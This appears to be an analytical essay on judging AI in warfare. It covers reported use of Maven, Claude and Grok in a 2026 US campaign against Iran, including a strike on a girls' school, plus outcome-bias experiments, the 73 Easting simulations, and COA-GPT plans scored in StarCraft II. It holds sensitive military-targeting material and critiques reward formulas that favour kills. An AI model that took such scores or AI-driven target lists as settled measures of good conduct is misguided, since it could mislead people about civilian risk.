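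The data company Palantir builds Maven. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar and written intelligence on a single map. Image-recognition models draw a box around anything that looks like a target, and an analyst checks the label. An algorithm then ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike it, and the operator compares them by time, distance and fuel before ordering the strike. Staff can also use language models to ask questions about all this material in ordinary words.

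During the campaign, only anonymous sources identified the language model. They told Manson it was Anthropic's Claude and that it was working well. Five people told The Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that American and Israeli forces both used Maven and that Claude partly powered the American version.

The anonymous accounts differ on what Claude did. The Post, as summarised by The Decoder, reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that also mentions "simulating battle scenarios". A source told CBS News that Claude mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports and that humans still drove the targeting. Defense One (2026) also disputed that Claude had planned the strikes, and described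 it as one part of Maven.

Even which model was used is uncertain. *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury in a Mississippi AI data* (Terrill, 2026) reported in June that Stanley had credited a different one, xAI's Grok, in a court statement. He called the strikes on 2,000 targets in the first four days "a testament" to the efficiency that Grok had made possible. The Justice Department filed the statement to help defeat a lawsuit against a power plant that supplies xAI's data centres. In another sentence of the statement, quoted in Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, Stanley credits the same strikes to Maven as a whole. His account is hard to reconcile with that of Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. CSIS quotes Michael as saying that the department had depended on a single AI vendor for its classified systems. That vendor was Anthropic. *AI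 and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) dates the approval of seven more vendors for the most secret networks to 1 May, two months after those strikes.

There is fairly good evidence that AI produced target lists and priorities, but almost none that it produced plans. No official or anonymous account shows an AI system writing the campaign plan. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that Maven can draft possible courses of action, but the Pentagon declined to give examples from Iran. Stanley also used the phrase "course of action" in March when describing how Maven carries a target from detection to strike. There it probably means which aircraft should hit a given building, a much smaller choice than whether to attack Iran's missile sites or its command posts first. In September, Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026)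 reported that the war had revealed a need for a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture.

### What the praise and blame rest on

Most of the praise is for speed and volume. CSIS says the first day's 1,000 targets were ten times what was possible before Maven. Cooper, whom Manson quotes, called the opening of the campaign nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 attack on Iraq, which US forces carried out without Maven. If they managed about half as much in 2003, the limit before Maven can hardly have been a tenth of the 2026 figure, unless the two comparisons count different things. CSIS has firmer evidence from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell with more than 2,000. This is evidence that Maven saves labour, but it does not show whether the targets were worth striking.

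Outsiders have mostly inferred Maven's contribution to the Iran war from the pace of the strikes. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance, and Al-Monitor (2026) wrote that one could assume it had played a central role, given 300 to 500 targets a day. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also relies on media reports on this point. But the pace of an air campaign also depends on how many aircraft and bombs are available and how well the enemy can shoot back.

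The number of targets does not measure progress either. DefenseScoop's article of 11 March gives a total of 5,500 and cites a report that President Trump saw "practically nothing left to target", but more than half of the 13,000 targets were still to come.

The drop in Iranian fire is better evidence because it relates to the purpose of the strikes. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said after ten days that Iran's drone attacks had fallen by 83% and its ballistic missile attacks by 90%. The bombing probably explains much of this, but Iran had also fired more than 2,000 drones and 500 missiles in the first days and may have been running short or saving the rest. The percentages also don't distinguish the effect of striking targets that Maven found from the effect of striking targets that analysts had known about for years.

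Seck (2026), in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*, takes her headline from a claim by Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command. Conley was in a position to know and may well be right. But a saved aircraft is one that would otherwise have been lost, so his claim needs an estimate of what would have happened without the tool.

The blame centres on a US missile strike that hit a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the war, killing at least 170 people. Reports attribute the error to out-of-date intelligence, and Al-Monitor notes that the building had once belonged to a military complex. If an old database entry still listed it as military, a staff without AI could have made the same mistake. Software that checked the entry against recent images might also have caught the mistake. To assign the AI a share of the blame, investigators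 would need to know who or what nominated the building as a target, what the system displayed, and what the people who approved the strike checked.

CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury* gives the aim as dismantling the Iranian regime's "security apparatus", but doesn't specify how much of it had to be dismantled. The end date is also unclear. The Pentagon says the operation ended on 5 May, but LaPorta's *Military personnel told last month to stop calling Iran conflict* reports that operations against Iran continued after the name was dropped. Anyone grading the campaign by its result would first have to choose which result to use and the date on which to measure it.

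### The AI's share

Even if everyone agreed that the campaign had succeeded, the success would belong to a staff that used AI and edited its output. Officers who struck bad suggestions from a target list made the software look better than it was, and those who ignored good ones made it look worse. The final list does not show whether the software did nearly all the work or the analysts rebuilt the list from scratch.

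The Pentagon could narrow this gap by comparing the lists that Maven suggested with the lists that commanders approved. This would show how much people changed the lists, but not whether they improved them. Few changes might mean that the suggestions were good, or that tired analysts approved them with little scrutiny. Kane and Chaudhry warn of the second possibility, which psychologists call *automation bias*, and argue that fluent recommendations with precise coordinates encourage it.

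The larger obstacle is that nobody fought the same campaign without AI. The 2003 war is not a valid substitute because the enemy, the weapons and the aim were all different. Israel's campaign isn't one either, since the Post's sources say that Israeli forces also used Maven. It is also unclear what a campaign without AI would have looked like. A staff that could prepare only 200 targets a day might have fought the same war more slowly, chosen fewer targets and thought more about each, or advised the president against a war that depended on volume. The AI's effect includes its influence on which campaign commanders thought possible, which a count of strikes doesn't measure.

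### Outcome bias

People still form a view despite these gaps in the evidence, and they tend to rely on the result instead. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, showed how strongly outcomes affect judgments of a decision even when people have every other fact they need.

In their first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions. One concerned a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The two versions of the case differ only in whether the man lives or dies. The students rated the quality of thinking behind the decision from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). Their average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he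 died. Because the same students saw both versions, many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably made the difference smaller.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) removed that problem in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* by showing each of 692 people only one version, and they found a larger gap. Baron and Hershey's third experiment used bets instead of surgery, so that the raters could not suspect the decision maker of knowing more than they did.

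| Decision | Raters | Scale | Mean after success | Mean after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician chooses bypass (Baron and Hershey, experiment 1) | 20 | −3 to 3 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Physician chooses bypass (experiment 2) | 41 | −30 to 30 | 19.9 | 15.7 |
| Man takes an 80% chance of $300 over a sure $200 (experiment 3) | 40 | −30 to 30 | 7.5 | −6.5 |
| Physician or patient chooses bypass (Aiyer and colleagues) | 692 | −3 to 3 | 1.78 | 0.68 |

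The third experiment also tested how learning the counterfactual affects people's ratings. When the man took the sure $200, raters gave him 15.1 if they heard that the bet would have lost and 9.3 if they heard that it would have won. So even a reviewer who could know how the war would have gone without Maven might misuse that knowledge by treating one lucky or unlucky alternative as proof of the plan's quality.

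Knowing about outcome bias does not remove it. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their first 20 students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no but showed the bias anyway. Aiyer and colleagues also found the bias among the 44 people in their sample who thought outcomes should not count.

In the fifth experiment, 111 students considered letting a classmate bet for them on the colour of a card. The classmate first drew from a deck with an unknown mix of colours and then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching made sense after a loss, which suggested that the unknown deck was poor, but less sense after a win. The students reacted the other way. After two wins, 13 became more willing to let the classmate decide and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

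Unlike these students, reviewers of a war do not know all the odds. Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome is fair evidence about a decision when the person judging it does not know what the decision maker knew. Outsiders know very little about what CENTCOM's staff saw on their screens, so they may reasonably think somewhat worse of the targeting process after Minab. But the stale intelligence is what counts against the process, and it would have counted just as much if the school had been empty that day. Baron and Hershey also observe that governments seldom set up inquiries into decisions that turned out well. Strikes that hit the wrong building but killed nobody may therefore never come to light, and a count of known disasters would miss them.

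### Pooling the strikes

Baron and Hershey acknowledge that people can still learn from outcomes within a sequence of similar decisions, just as repeated draws reveal the mix of cards in a deck. An air campaign is such a sequence, and Epic Fury's thousands of strikes far outnumber the 173 executions that each plan needed in the earlier comparison. Reviewers could check a random sample of strikes afterwards and calculate how often the weapon hit and how often the staff had identified the target correctly.

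The campaign included enough strikes for a useful comparison. If analysts working alone misidentified 5% of targets and analysts using Maven misidentified 3%, about 1,500 strikes of each kind would be enough to detect the difference, by the same standards as in the earlier example. Detecting a difference between 5% and 4% would take about 6,700 strikes of each kind, slightly more than the campaign's total.

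Strikes are not independent draws, however. Suppose that targets come in batches of 50, each resting on the same intelligence file, and that errors within a batch have a correlation of 0.1. Statisticians then divide the sample by

$$1 + (50 - 1) \times 0.1 = 5.9,$$

so 13,000 targets carry about as much information as 2,200 independent ones. That would still pin down an error rate of 5% to within about one percentage point.

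As with the bold and cautious plans, the totals would also mislead if the situations differed, for instance if Maven handled fixed sites and analysts handled moving launchers. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, finds no evidence that early military AI reduced harm in Somalia, and reports that civilian harm increased when the US introduced it. This is the right kind of evidence to collect, but the increase may also have come from a change in the pace or kind of strikes.

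For target identification, the military could run a better test than comparing periods. It could give the same file to two teams, one with Maven and one without, and have a third group check both answers without knowing which was which. This would provide a counterfactual, because a file, unlike a battle, can be worked through twice. The third group would need evidence that doesn't come from the AI tools, which also helped assess battle damage in Iran, according to the Post's reporting as quoted by Defense One. A system that misidentifies a school as a barracks may later record the destroyed building as a barracks too.

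Whether the campaign was well conceived is a separate matter. If $D$ stands for the damage that all the strikes do together, the chance of reaching the aim is

$$\Pr(\text{aim}) = \sum_d \Pr(D = d)\,\Pr(\text{aim} \mid D = d).$$

Pooling the results of many strikes gives a good estimate of the first factor, how likely the force is to do a given amount of damage. The second factor is how likely that damage is to achieve what the government wants. Every strike in the campaign relies on the same assumption about this second factor, so recording more hits doesn't test the assumption any better. Even if all 13,000 weapons hit the right buildings, Iran's security apparatus could survive because its leaders had dispersed or new officers had replaced the dead ones.

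Reviewers can pool strike results to assess some effects above the level of a single strike. For example, they could check whether missile launches fell sooner in districts that US forces bombed early than in those they bombed late. But there are far fewer districts than strikes, and the districts affect one another because Iran can move launchers between them. The campaign as a whole is a single case. CSIS notes reports that Claude was also used in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but a raid to seize one man is too different from a 38-day bombing campaign to count as a second case.

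## Replaying the Battle of 73 Easting

A computer simulation seems to let analysts rerun a battle with one condition changed, which neither of these wars allowed. They can trust the rerun more if they know in detail how the real battle went, because they can first check the simulation against it. Few battles are as well recorded as 73 Easting, which American and Iraqi tanks fought in the desert on 26 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War.

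The US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment was scouting ahead of a corps that had turned east to attack the Republican Guard, Iraq's best forces. A sandstorm kept aircraft away and cut visibility to a few hundred metres. At about four in the afternoon, a troop of 9 M1 tanks and 12 Bradleys (lighter armoured vehicles) ran into a Guard brigade near 73 Easting, a north–south line on the map. The troop's commander, Captain H. R. McMaster, attacked at once, and the neighbouring troops soon did the same. In about 40 minutes McMaster's troop hit 37 T-72 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) puts the brigade's losses at 113 armoured vehicles. Iraqi fire destroyed one Bradley and killed one American.

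### Recording the battle

The US Army, DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA, a research centre that works for the Pentagon) soon set out to record the battle. The team walked the battlefield, interviewed participants and reviewed the surviving records, including radio traffic, according to *73 Easting*, the proceedings of a conference on the project (Orlansky and Thorpe, 1992). Defense Media Network reports that the researchers also mapped every Iraqi wreck and retraced the movements of each American vehicle. They fed the data into SIMNET, a network of vehicle simulators, so that a viewer could watch any moment of the battle from any vehicle on either side. IDA's president, Larry Welch, told the conference that analysts could now replay the battle "until we understand what happened and what drove the outcome".

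The team also used the replay to correct the record. Biddle explains that they entered everything they knew, looked for gaps and contradictions, showed the result to soldiers who had been there, revised the data and repeated the process. This is a good way to catch conflicting accounts, such as two witnesses putting the same tank in different places. But it may also have shaped what the soldiers remembered, since the replay vividly showed them events they had seen through a sandstorm.

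The finished data were extremely precise about where vehicles stood but much weaker on what the Iraqis in and around them were doing. They gave the position of each Iraqi vehicle, and the track of each American vehicle over six hours, to the nearest metre. For many Iraqi vehicles they also gave the hull's direction to within one degree. In *73 Easting Battle Replication* (1992), Christenson and Zirkle, who used the data at IDA, list what was still missing. Aircraft had destroyed at least three of the Iraqi tanks before the battle, but nobody knew which ones. Army analysts who built their own version believed that aircraft had destroyed everything in one of the three Iraqi positions, but Christenson and Zirkle saw no evidence for this. They put 147 Iraqi foot soldiers in their scenario, while the Army's had 310. Nobody knew how many of the Iraqi vehicles had crews inside when the shooting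 began.

### The battle inside Janus

SIMNET was good for showing the battle to its veterans but slow for running many variations, so the analysts used Janus for those. Janus is an Army simulation that represents every tank separately and uses chance to determine combat results. An operator enters a route and a timetable for each vehicle, and the program calculates who sees whom, who fires and who is hit. Christenson and Zirkle's scenario set 28 M1s and 37 Bradleys against 91 Iraqi tanks and infantry carriers.

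The analysts had planned to adjust the model until its results matched history. They expected the simulated Americans to lose too many vehicles, and thought they might have to compensate by leaving some Iraqi tanks without crews. But the vehicle losses were close to the real ones on the first attempt. Biddle gives the average simulated loss as two American vehicles. The match is better evidence than it would have been after tuning, because analysts who can adjust enough settings can make almost any model reproduce a single battle.

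The simulated tanks, however, fired 477 rounds on average, while the real ones had fired 125. Christenson and Zirkle were not worried, because they could name the likely causes. They had no data on the depleted-uranium shells that the real M1s carried, so they substituted less lethal shells, and their simulated crews also wasted shots on trucks and empty sand banks. Even so, the model produced the right number of destroyed vehicles through a different kind of firefight.

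Christenson and Zirkle then reran the battle under different conditions. American crews had thermal sights, which detect heat and could see 1,500 metres or more through the storm, while Iraqi crews relied on ordinary optics. Turning all the Iraqi vehicles to face the attack made almost no difference. In clear weather, the two sides lost about equal numbers of vehicles. When the Iraqis also had thermal sights, they destroyed nearly two American vehicles for each one they lost, and when their vehicles also faced the attack, they destroyed about 65 of the 67 attacking vehicles. Christenson and Zirkle concluded that better sensors strongly influenced the result. They also warned that the clear-weather run did not show how the real battle would have gone on a clear day, because commanders would have called in aircraft and probably used different tactics.

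### Biddle's experiments

Biddle, then also at IDA, used the same scenario to help explain why Coalition losses were so low across the whole war. Fewer than one soldier in 3,000 died, less than a tenth of the Israeli rate in 1967. Biddle thought that American technology and Iraqi incompetence had multiplied each other's effects, and that neither was enough alone. Most commentators credited one or the other.

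Biddle concentrated on two Iraqi mistakes. The Guard had parked its vehicles on the surface behind loose piles of sand, which showed the Americans where to aim and could not stop a tank shell. A Western army would have dug a ramp for each tank, so that the tank could wait below ground with only the commander's hatch showing and drive up to fire when the commander saw a target. The Iraqi observation posts had also failed to warn the brigade. This mattered because weeks of bombing had taught crews to stay out of their vehicles and run for shelter when they heard explosions. Many apparently took the first American shells for an air raid. The simulation represents air supremacy indirectly, by leaving Iraqi vehicles without full crews unless somebody warns the crews in time.

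Biddle corrected these mistakes, took away American advantages, and in one run spoiled the American attack by splitting it into small groups that arrived one after another.

| Iraqi defence | American attack | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Poor positions, no warning (as in the real battle) | Thermal sights and air supremacy | 2 |
| Good positions, no warning | Thermal sights and air supremacy | 5 |
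| Poor positions, warning | Thermal sights and air supremacy | about 2 |
| Good positions, warning | Thermal sights and air supremacy | almost 50 |
| Poor positions, no warning | Air supremacy only | 16 |
| Poor positions, warning | Air supremacy only | 39 |
| Poor positions, no warning | Neither | 40 |
| Poor positions, no warning | Thermal sights and air supremacy, but strung out | more than 25 |

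The two Iraqi mistakes interacted. In the simulation, better Iraqi positions alone increased American losses by three vehicles, and a warning alone barely changed them. If these effects simply added up, correcting both mistakes would have raised American losses from two to about five. Instead, they rose to almost 50, more than 70% of the force, while Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30.

The mechanism is plausible. A thermal sight helps at long range only if the target is exposed, and a tank below ground shows almost nothing. The Americans had to come close before the shooting started, and by then the Iraqi crews, who had been warned, were ready for them. If the Iraqis made either mistake, the Americans could still exploit it by destroying exposed tanks from far away or catching well-hidden ones before their crews had climbed in.

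In most of these runs, Biddle changed the equipment or the defence. Only the strung-out attack changed how the Americans carried out the operation, so it is the closest to a comparison of two plans. It suggests that keeping the force together saved more than 20 vehicles. But no competent staff would have chosen a strung-out attack, which Biddle included to represent poorly trained troops.

### What a simulated counterfactual assumes

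Let $L_0$ be the American losses in the battle as the two sides fought it and $L_1$ the losses they would have had under some changed condition. Let $\hat{L}_0$ and $\hat{L}_1$ be the simulated versions. The simulation estimates the effect of the change as $\hat{L}_1 - \hat{L}_0$, and the error in that estimate is

$$(\hat{L}_1 - \hat{L}_0) - (L_1 - L_0) = (\hat{L}_1 - L_1) - (\hat{L}_0 - L_0).$$

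Checking the model against history measures only the last bracket. That bracket is small here, at 2 − 1 = 1 vehicle. The other bracket contains $L_1$, the counterfactual, which nobody can observe. Biddle's simulation shows almost 50 losses against a well-prepared defence, but the real figure might have been 50 or 15, and we cannot tell which from the model's good match with the actual battle. To rely on the estimate, an analyst has to assume that the model would be about as accurate for the changed battle as it was for the real one.

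That assumption would be reasonable if the model matched the real battle for the right reasons, but Biddle's table shows that the match leaves important causes undecided. When the Iraqi positions are poor and the Americans have thermal sights, the Americans lose about two vehicles whether or not the Iraqis have a warning. The real loss of one vehicle fits both versions, so it cannot show whether surprise mattered. Details of the fighting provide better evidence, such as the 18 minutes that passed in one troop's sector before anyone saw the Iraqis return fire. Reproducing this delay as well as the losses and the ammunition used would be a much harder test for the model.

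Some errors that are harmless in a replay of the real battle may also become serious when the battle is changed. Christenson and Zirkle made the American shells too weak and the Iraqi vehicles too well protected. This hardly affected the losses, presumably because the Americans could see so much further that they had time to keep firing. At short range, where both sides see each other, a shell that fails to kill gives the enemy a chance to shoot back. If Biddle's runs used the same ammunition data, the weak shells could explain part of the jump from 2 losses to almost 50.

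The visibility settings matter for the same reason. The Army's sandstorm file for Janus would not run on IDA's version of the program, so Christenson and Zirkle manually capped the range of ordinary optics at 400 metres. The cap was reasonable, since reports of the weather gave a usual range of 400 to 600 metres, but it helped determine the gap between the two sides' vision, which they then found to be decisive.

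How an analyst represents a changed condition can matter even more. The Army's analysts also used Janus to simulate better Iraqi positions at 73 Easting, but they assumed that the tanks' turrets always showed above their holes. Biddle reports that their results were much closer to his runs with one mistake corrected, in which the Americans lost two to five vehicles. He considers the Army's version an incomplete improvement, and Western practice supports him. Even so, his most striking result depends on how the simulated tanks use their holes, and the real battle can't be used to check this because no Iraqi tank there fought from such a position.

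Another difficulty is the skill of the simulated Iraqis. Janus gives every crew American-standard skills unless the analyst deliberately adds mistakes, and Biddle added only two, poorly dug positions and poorly posted scouts. Once he removed them, the defenders were close to an American brigade with Iraqi equipment. Biddle acknowledges that the real Guard would have needed sweeping reforms to fight so well. The run therefore does not show what would have happened if the same Iraqis had corrected only those two mistakes.

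Finally, every vehicle kept to its historical route, apart from the delays in the strung-out attack. Biddle defends this by pointing out that the American movements did not depend on the conditions he changed, and McMaster told him in an interview that he would have planned the attack the same way. That is good evidence about how the attack would have started, but weaker evidence about what McMaster would have done after losing a third of his tanks. His regiment's task was to find the Guard and hold it in place for the heavier divisions behind, so he could have stopped and waited for them. An Iraqi commander with proper warning could have called for artillery, moved his reserves or withdrawn. The simulation may exaggerate the losses because its fixed routes kept both sides from changing their plans.

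### The dispute over Biddle's inference

In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), Biddle answers several critics. By his account, Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts objected that his analysis rested "almost entirely" on a computer reconstruction of one short engagement. He replies that the simulation took up about eight of the original article's 40 pages. He says he had already tested the rival explanations against other evidence from the war and used the simulation only to test his own.

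The reply refutes the charge that he had no evidence besides Janus. For example, he had pointed to the Army's National Training Center in California, where American units with M1 tanks regularly lose mock battles to a highly skilled opponent with simulated Soviet equipment. This supports his view that good tanks do not guarantee low losses. It gives less support for the size of the effect at 73 Easting, where the estimate of almost 50 vehicles comes from Janus alone.

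Another critic, Daryl Press, used real battles to argue that superior skill and superior technology had each been enough on its own. At Burqan, US Marines with older equipment beat off an Iraqi attack without loss, which suggested to Press that skill was enough. At Wadi al Batin, M1s won at close range, which suggested to him that technology was enough. Biddle answers that the Marines at Burqan were mostly defending, which is easier than attacking prepared positions. He also denies that Wadi al Batin shows what skilled defenders could do, because at least 76 Iraqi tanks there scored no more than 11 hits at point-blank range, though they still knocked out four M1s.

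Press compares real battles, but they differ from 73 Easting in several ways at once, so he cannot isolate the effect of skill. Biddle can hold everything constant except skill, but only in a simulated battle. He complains that Press ignored the simulation results, although anyone who doubts that Janus can represent a skilled Iraqi defence has little reason to be persuaded by them. Even with 73 Easting recorded better than any other battle of the war, the question of why the Coalition won with so few casualties was still unsettled ten years later. Press (2001), in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, still credited the superior training and equipment of American and British ground troops, and called air power "neither sufficient nor necessary".

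### Testing combat models

In 1991, the year of the battle, Paul Davis and Donald Blumenthal of the RAND Corporation complained in *The Base of Sand Problem* that the Pentagon was relying more and more on combat models with little empirical research behind them. The Gulf War had just provided an example of poor prediction. According to Biddle, analysts had tried hard to predict Coalition losses using the best methods available, but every published forecast was too high, the best by a factor of three and most by a factor of more than ten. Not all of those forecasts came from computer models, but they show how unreliable the methods of the time were outside the wars that had shaped them.

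73 Easting supplied some of the missing data. Christenson and Zirkle carried out a check that modellers call *retrodiction*, which means recreating the starting conditions of a past event and seeing whether the model produces the known result. One battle is a weak test, however, because a freak outcome can make a good model look wrong or a bad one look right.

Testing a model on many battles reduces this problem. The Dupuy Institute's *Base of Sand problem*, a collection of posts, describes a 1996 test of one model against 76 battalion-sized engagements from the First World War onwards. The institute presents the test as proof that this approach is practical and useful, but notes that some American modellers are sceptical. With 76 battles, an analyst can find out whether a model regularly favours the attacker or underestimates losses. The data are less detailed, though, because nobody in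 1918 recorded every vehicle's position to the nearest metre.

The US Defense Department defines validation in terms of a model's intended use, and Janus should be judged the same way. Christenson and Zirkle noted that Janus had begun as a training tool and was awkward to use for analysis. A model can be realistic enough to give officers useful practice without being accurate enough to show which of two plans would have led to fewer deaths. This distinction also applies when researchers use a simulator to score plans written by AI.

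Before an exercise at the National Training Center, a modeller could use Janus to predict how two different attacks would go. The Army could then have similar units try each attack several times against the same opponent. This would test whether the model gets the difference between plans right, which neither 73 Easting nor the 76 engagements can do, because each commander in a real battle carried out only one plan. The exercise would still be mock combat, in which nobody is afraid of being killed.

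## COA-GPT and the simulated score

Analysts could at least check Janus against one real battle. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) of the US Army Research Laboratory describe an early attempt to score a language model's plans by simulated combat. It had no such check, because the combat took place in a modified version of StarCraft II, a science-fiction strategy game. The language model proposes a course of action, a program turns it into orders for simulated units, and a points formula grades the battle that follows. The simulator supplies a verifiable outcome, which Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues observe is missing from real operational planning.

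### From prompt to orders

The language model was OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, or GPT-4-Vision when the input included a map. Goecks and Waytowich instructed it through a prompt and did not train it for the task. The prompt tells the model to act as a commander's assistant and includes a few lines of doctrine naming the standard forms of manoeuvre and the basic offensive and defensive tasks. The mission is to cross a river from west to east over several bridges, destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective in the far corner of the map. The prompt also lists every unit on both sides with its type and exact position, so the model plans with perfect intelligence.

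The model must give each friendly unit one of two commands: move to a point and fight whatever it meets on the way, or go after one particular enemy unit. The model returns these commands with a name for the plan and a short description of the strategy. The prompt calls for the description to explain why the plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, criteria close to those in joint doctrine, but the game runs only the commands.

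A commander can view the plan as arrows on a map and type comments, and the model then rewrites it. In the experiment, Goecks and Waytowich used the same two comments on every plan. The first told both friendly aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation. The second sent the scout unit alone to one of the four bridges and split the remaining ground forces into two groups to advance on the enemy's two artillery units. Together, the comments told every unit what to do, so a better score afterward shows that the model can follow instructions, but the improvement came largely from the person who wrote them.

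### What earns points

The scenario, Operation TigerClaw, sets 16 friendly units, nine of them armoured, against 17 hostile ones. Each is a unit from the game with altered speed, range and damage. A "siege tank", for example, stands for an Abrams. The game's built-in AI controls the hostile units, which defend by moving to fixed positions at the three main crossings and firing at whatever comes within range. Their one aviation unit flies a fixed patrol.

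The scoring rule is older than COA-GPT. Waytowich, Hare and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration*, devised it to train reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn points. Such a rule is called a *reward function*. This one comes to

$$R = 10\,(C - B + E - F),$$

where $C$ is the number of friendly units that advance over a bridge, $B$ the number that retreat back over one, $E$ the number of enemy units destroyed and $F$ the number of friendly units lost. If all 16 units crossed once and destroyed all 17 enemies without loss, the score would be 330.

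In this experiment, the formula defines a good plan. As both papers describe it, the formula gives no points for seizing the objective, although the mission requires that, and it doesn't count time or fuel. The best trained agent in the 2022 paper drove its tanks nearly four times as far as a human player had, and Waytowich and colleagues acknowledge that this could have used more fuel. A real armoured force driving that far might have run out of fuel.

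### The results

Goecks and Waytowich compared COA-GPT with the agents from the 2022 paper, each of which had trained in about 112,000 simulated battles. Some of these agents had trained with a curriculum that started them near the end of a battle a human had played, then gradually moved the starting point earlier. The 2022 paper gives their average losses but not the spread.

| Who commanded | Friendly units lost (of 16) | Enemy units destroyed (of 17) |
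|---|---|---|
| Human demonstration | 2.80 | 17.00 |
| Agent with curriculum, map image as input | 2.94 | 13.17 |
| Agent with curriculum, unit data as input | 10.66 | 13.08 |
| Agent without curriculum, map image as input | 13.57 | 15.02 |
| Agent without curriculum, unit data as input | 11.22 | 12.33 |

COA-GPT wrote five plans in each condition, and the researchers ran each plan ten times. Even without human comments, the text-only version had a higher average score than any of the trained agents, and the version that also received a map scored about the same as they did. Human comments raised the average scores and reduced their spread. The best version averaged 3.4% less than a human expert who played the scenario 15 times, though the expert's scores varied more. Goecks and Waytowich chart the means and standard deviations, and the 3.4% is the only score difference they state as a number.

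All versions of COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the baselines did and destroyed about as many enemies. The human expert lost the fewest units and destroyed the most. If COA-GPT still beat the trained agents on total score, its lead must have come from bridge crossings, the only other part of the formula, assuming both papers counted crossings in the same way. The formula favours sending every unit across, because a unit that crosses and then dies earns 10 points and loses 10, which leaves it level with a unit that never moved. If it destroys one enemy before dying, it finishes 10 points ahead.

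The 50 runs also provide less evidence than 50 independent runs would. StarCraft II is mostly deterministic, so ten runs of the same plan give similar results, and Goecks and Waytowich attribute the spread in results to differences between the plans. The runs are therefore not independent, just as air strikes based on the same intelligence file are not. If the correlation among runs of one plan is close to 1, the 50 runs provide about as much information as five independent runs. The standard error of each average is then about 45% of the standard deviation, compared with 14% for 50 independent runs.

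### The price of a lost unit

The formula treats one friendly unit as worth exactly one enemy unit. To see how much depends on this, multiply friendly losses by a weight $w$:

$$R_w = 10\,(C - B + E - wF).$$

Take two invented plans for TigerClaw, one bold and one careful, in which nobody retreats.

| Plan | Units across | Enemies destroyed | Units lost | Score at $w = 1$ | Score at $w = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
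| Bold | 16 | 15 | 9 | 220 | 175 |
| Careful | 14 | 11 | 4 | 210 | 190 |

The bold plan scores higher than the other plan under the published formula, but lower if a friendly unit counts for one and a half enemy units. The ranking switches at $w = 1.2$. Both columns use the same battles, so more runs could not settle which plan is better.

Such reversals can happen with real data too. Of the two agents without a curriculum, the one that saw the map destroyed more enemies but also lost more of its own units. Without the bridge points, it scores 14.5 to the other's 11.1 at the published weight, but falls behind once $w$ exceeds about 1.15. No experiment can show whether 1 or 1.2 is the right weight. An army that replaces its tanks faster than the enemy might accept a weight below 1, while one that cannot replace them would want a higher weight. In the first version of their paper, Goecks and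 Waytowich wrote that staff could adjust the selection criteria, for example to reduce the danger to their own forces. That makes the weight the commander's choice, whereas the experiment fixed it in advance.

Some rankings are the same for every positive weight $w$. For example, the human demonstration lost fewer units and destroyed more enemies than every trained agent, so a score combining those two counts ranks it above all of them.

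In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), a major in the Italian Army, compares COA-GPT's count of enemy losses with the body counts of the Vietnam War. He worries that the plan with the most kills could look best even when a manoeuvre through a gap in the defence would have avoided much of the fighting. The formula can produce such a ranking. A force that got all 16 units to the objective without a fight would score 160, while one that destroyed all 17 enemies after crossing but lost 15 of its own units would score 180. This ranking is defensible for TigerClaw, because the mission includes destroying the enemy, but it would be perverse if the purpose were to reach a town in time to relieve a garrison.

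He also notes that the score leaves out collateral damage, which researchers can measure in a simulation. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) scores language models on how often they strike civilian and dual-use targets and how many simulated civilian casualties they tolerate. Adding such measures to the formula would make it more complete, but someone would then have to decide how much weight to give a civilian life relative to an enemy unit.

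### A passive enemy and obedient units

Even with an agreed formula, the score depends on an enemy who barely reacts. Two columns can advance on the artillery at its listed position because the defenders hold their ground and send no reserves. If a plan left one flank open, the enemy would not exploit it. Goecks and Waytowich call this opponent "simplistic" and want future simulations to model an enemy commander's intentions.

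Gallitelli calls the danger "tactical overfitting", meaning plans that are perfect for the simulated world and fail outside it. The concern applies more to the trained agents than to COA-GPT, since the agents had trained against the same script for 112,000 battles and the language model had not trained against it at all. But a staff that asked the model for a hundred plans and kept the highest-scoring one would bring the problem back, because it would tend to select the plan that best exploited the script.

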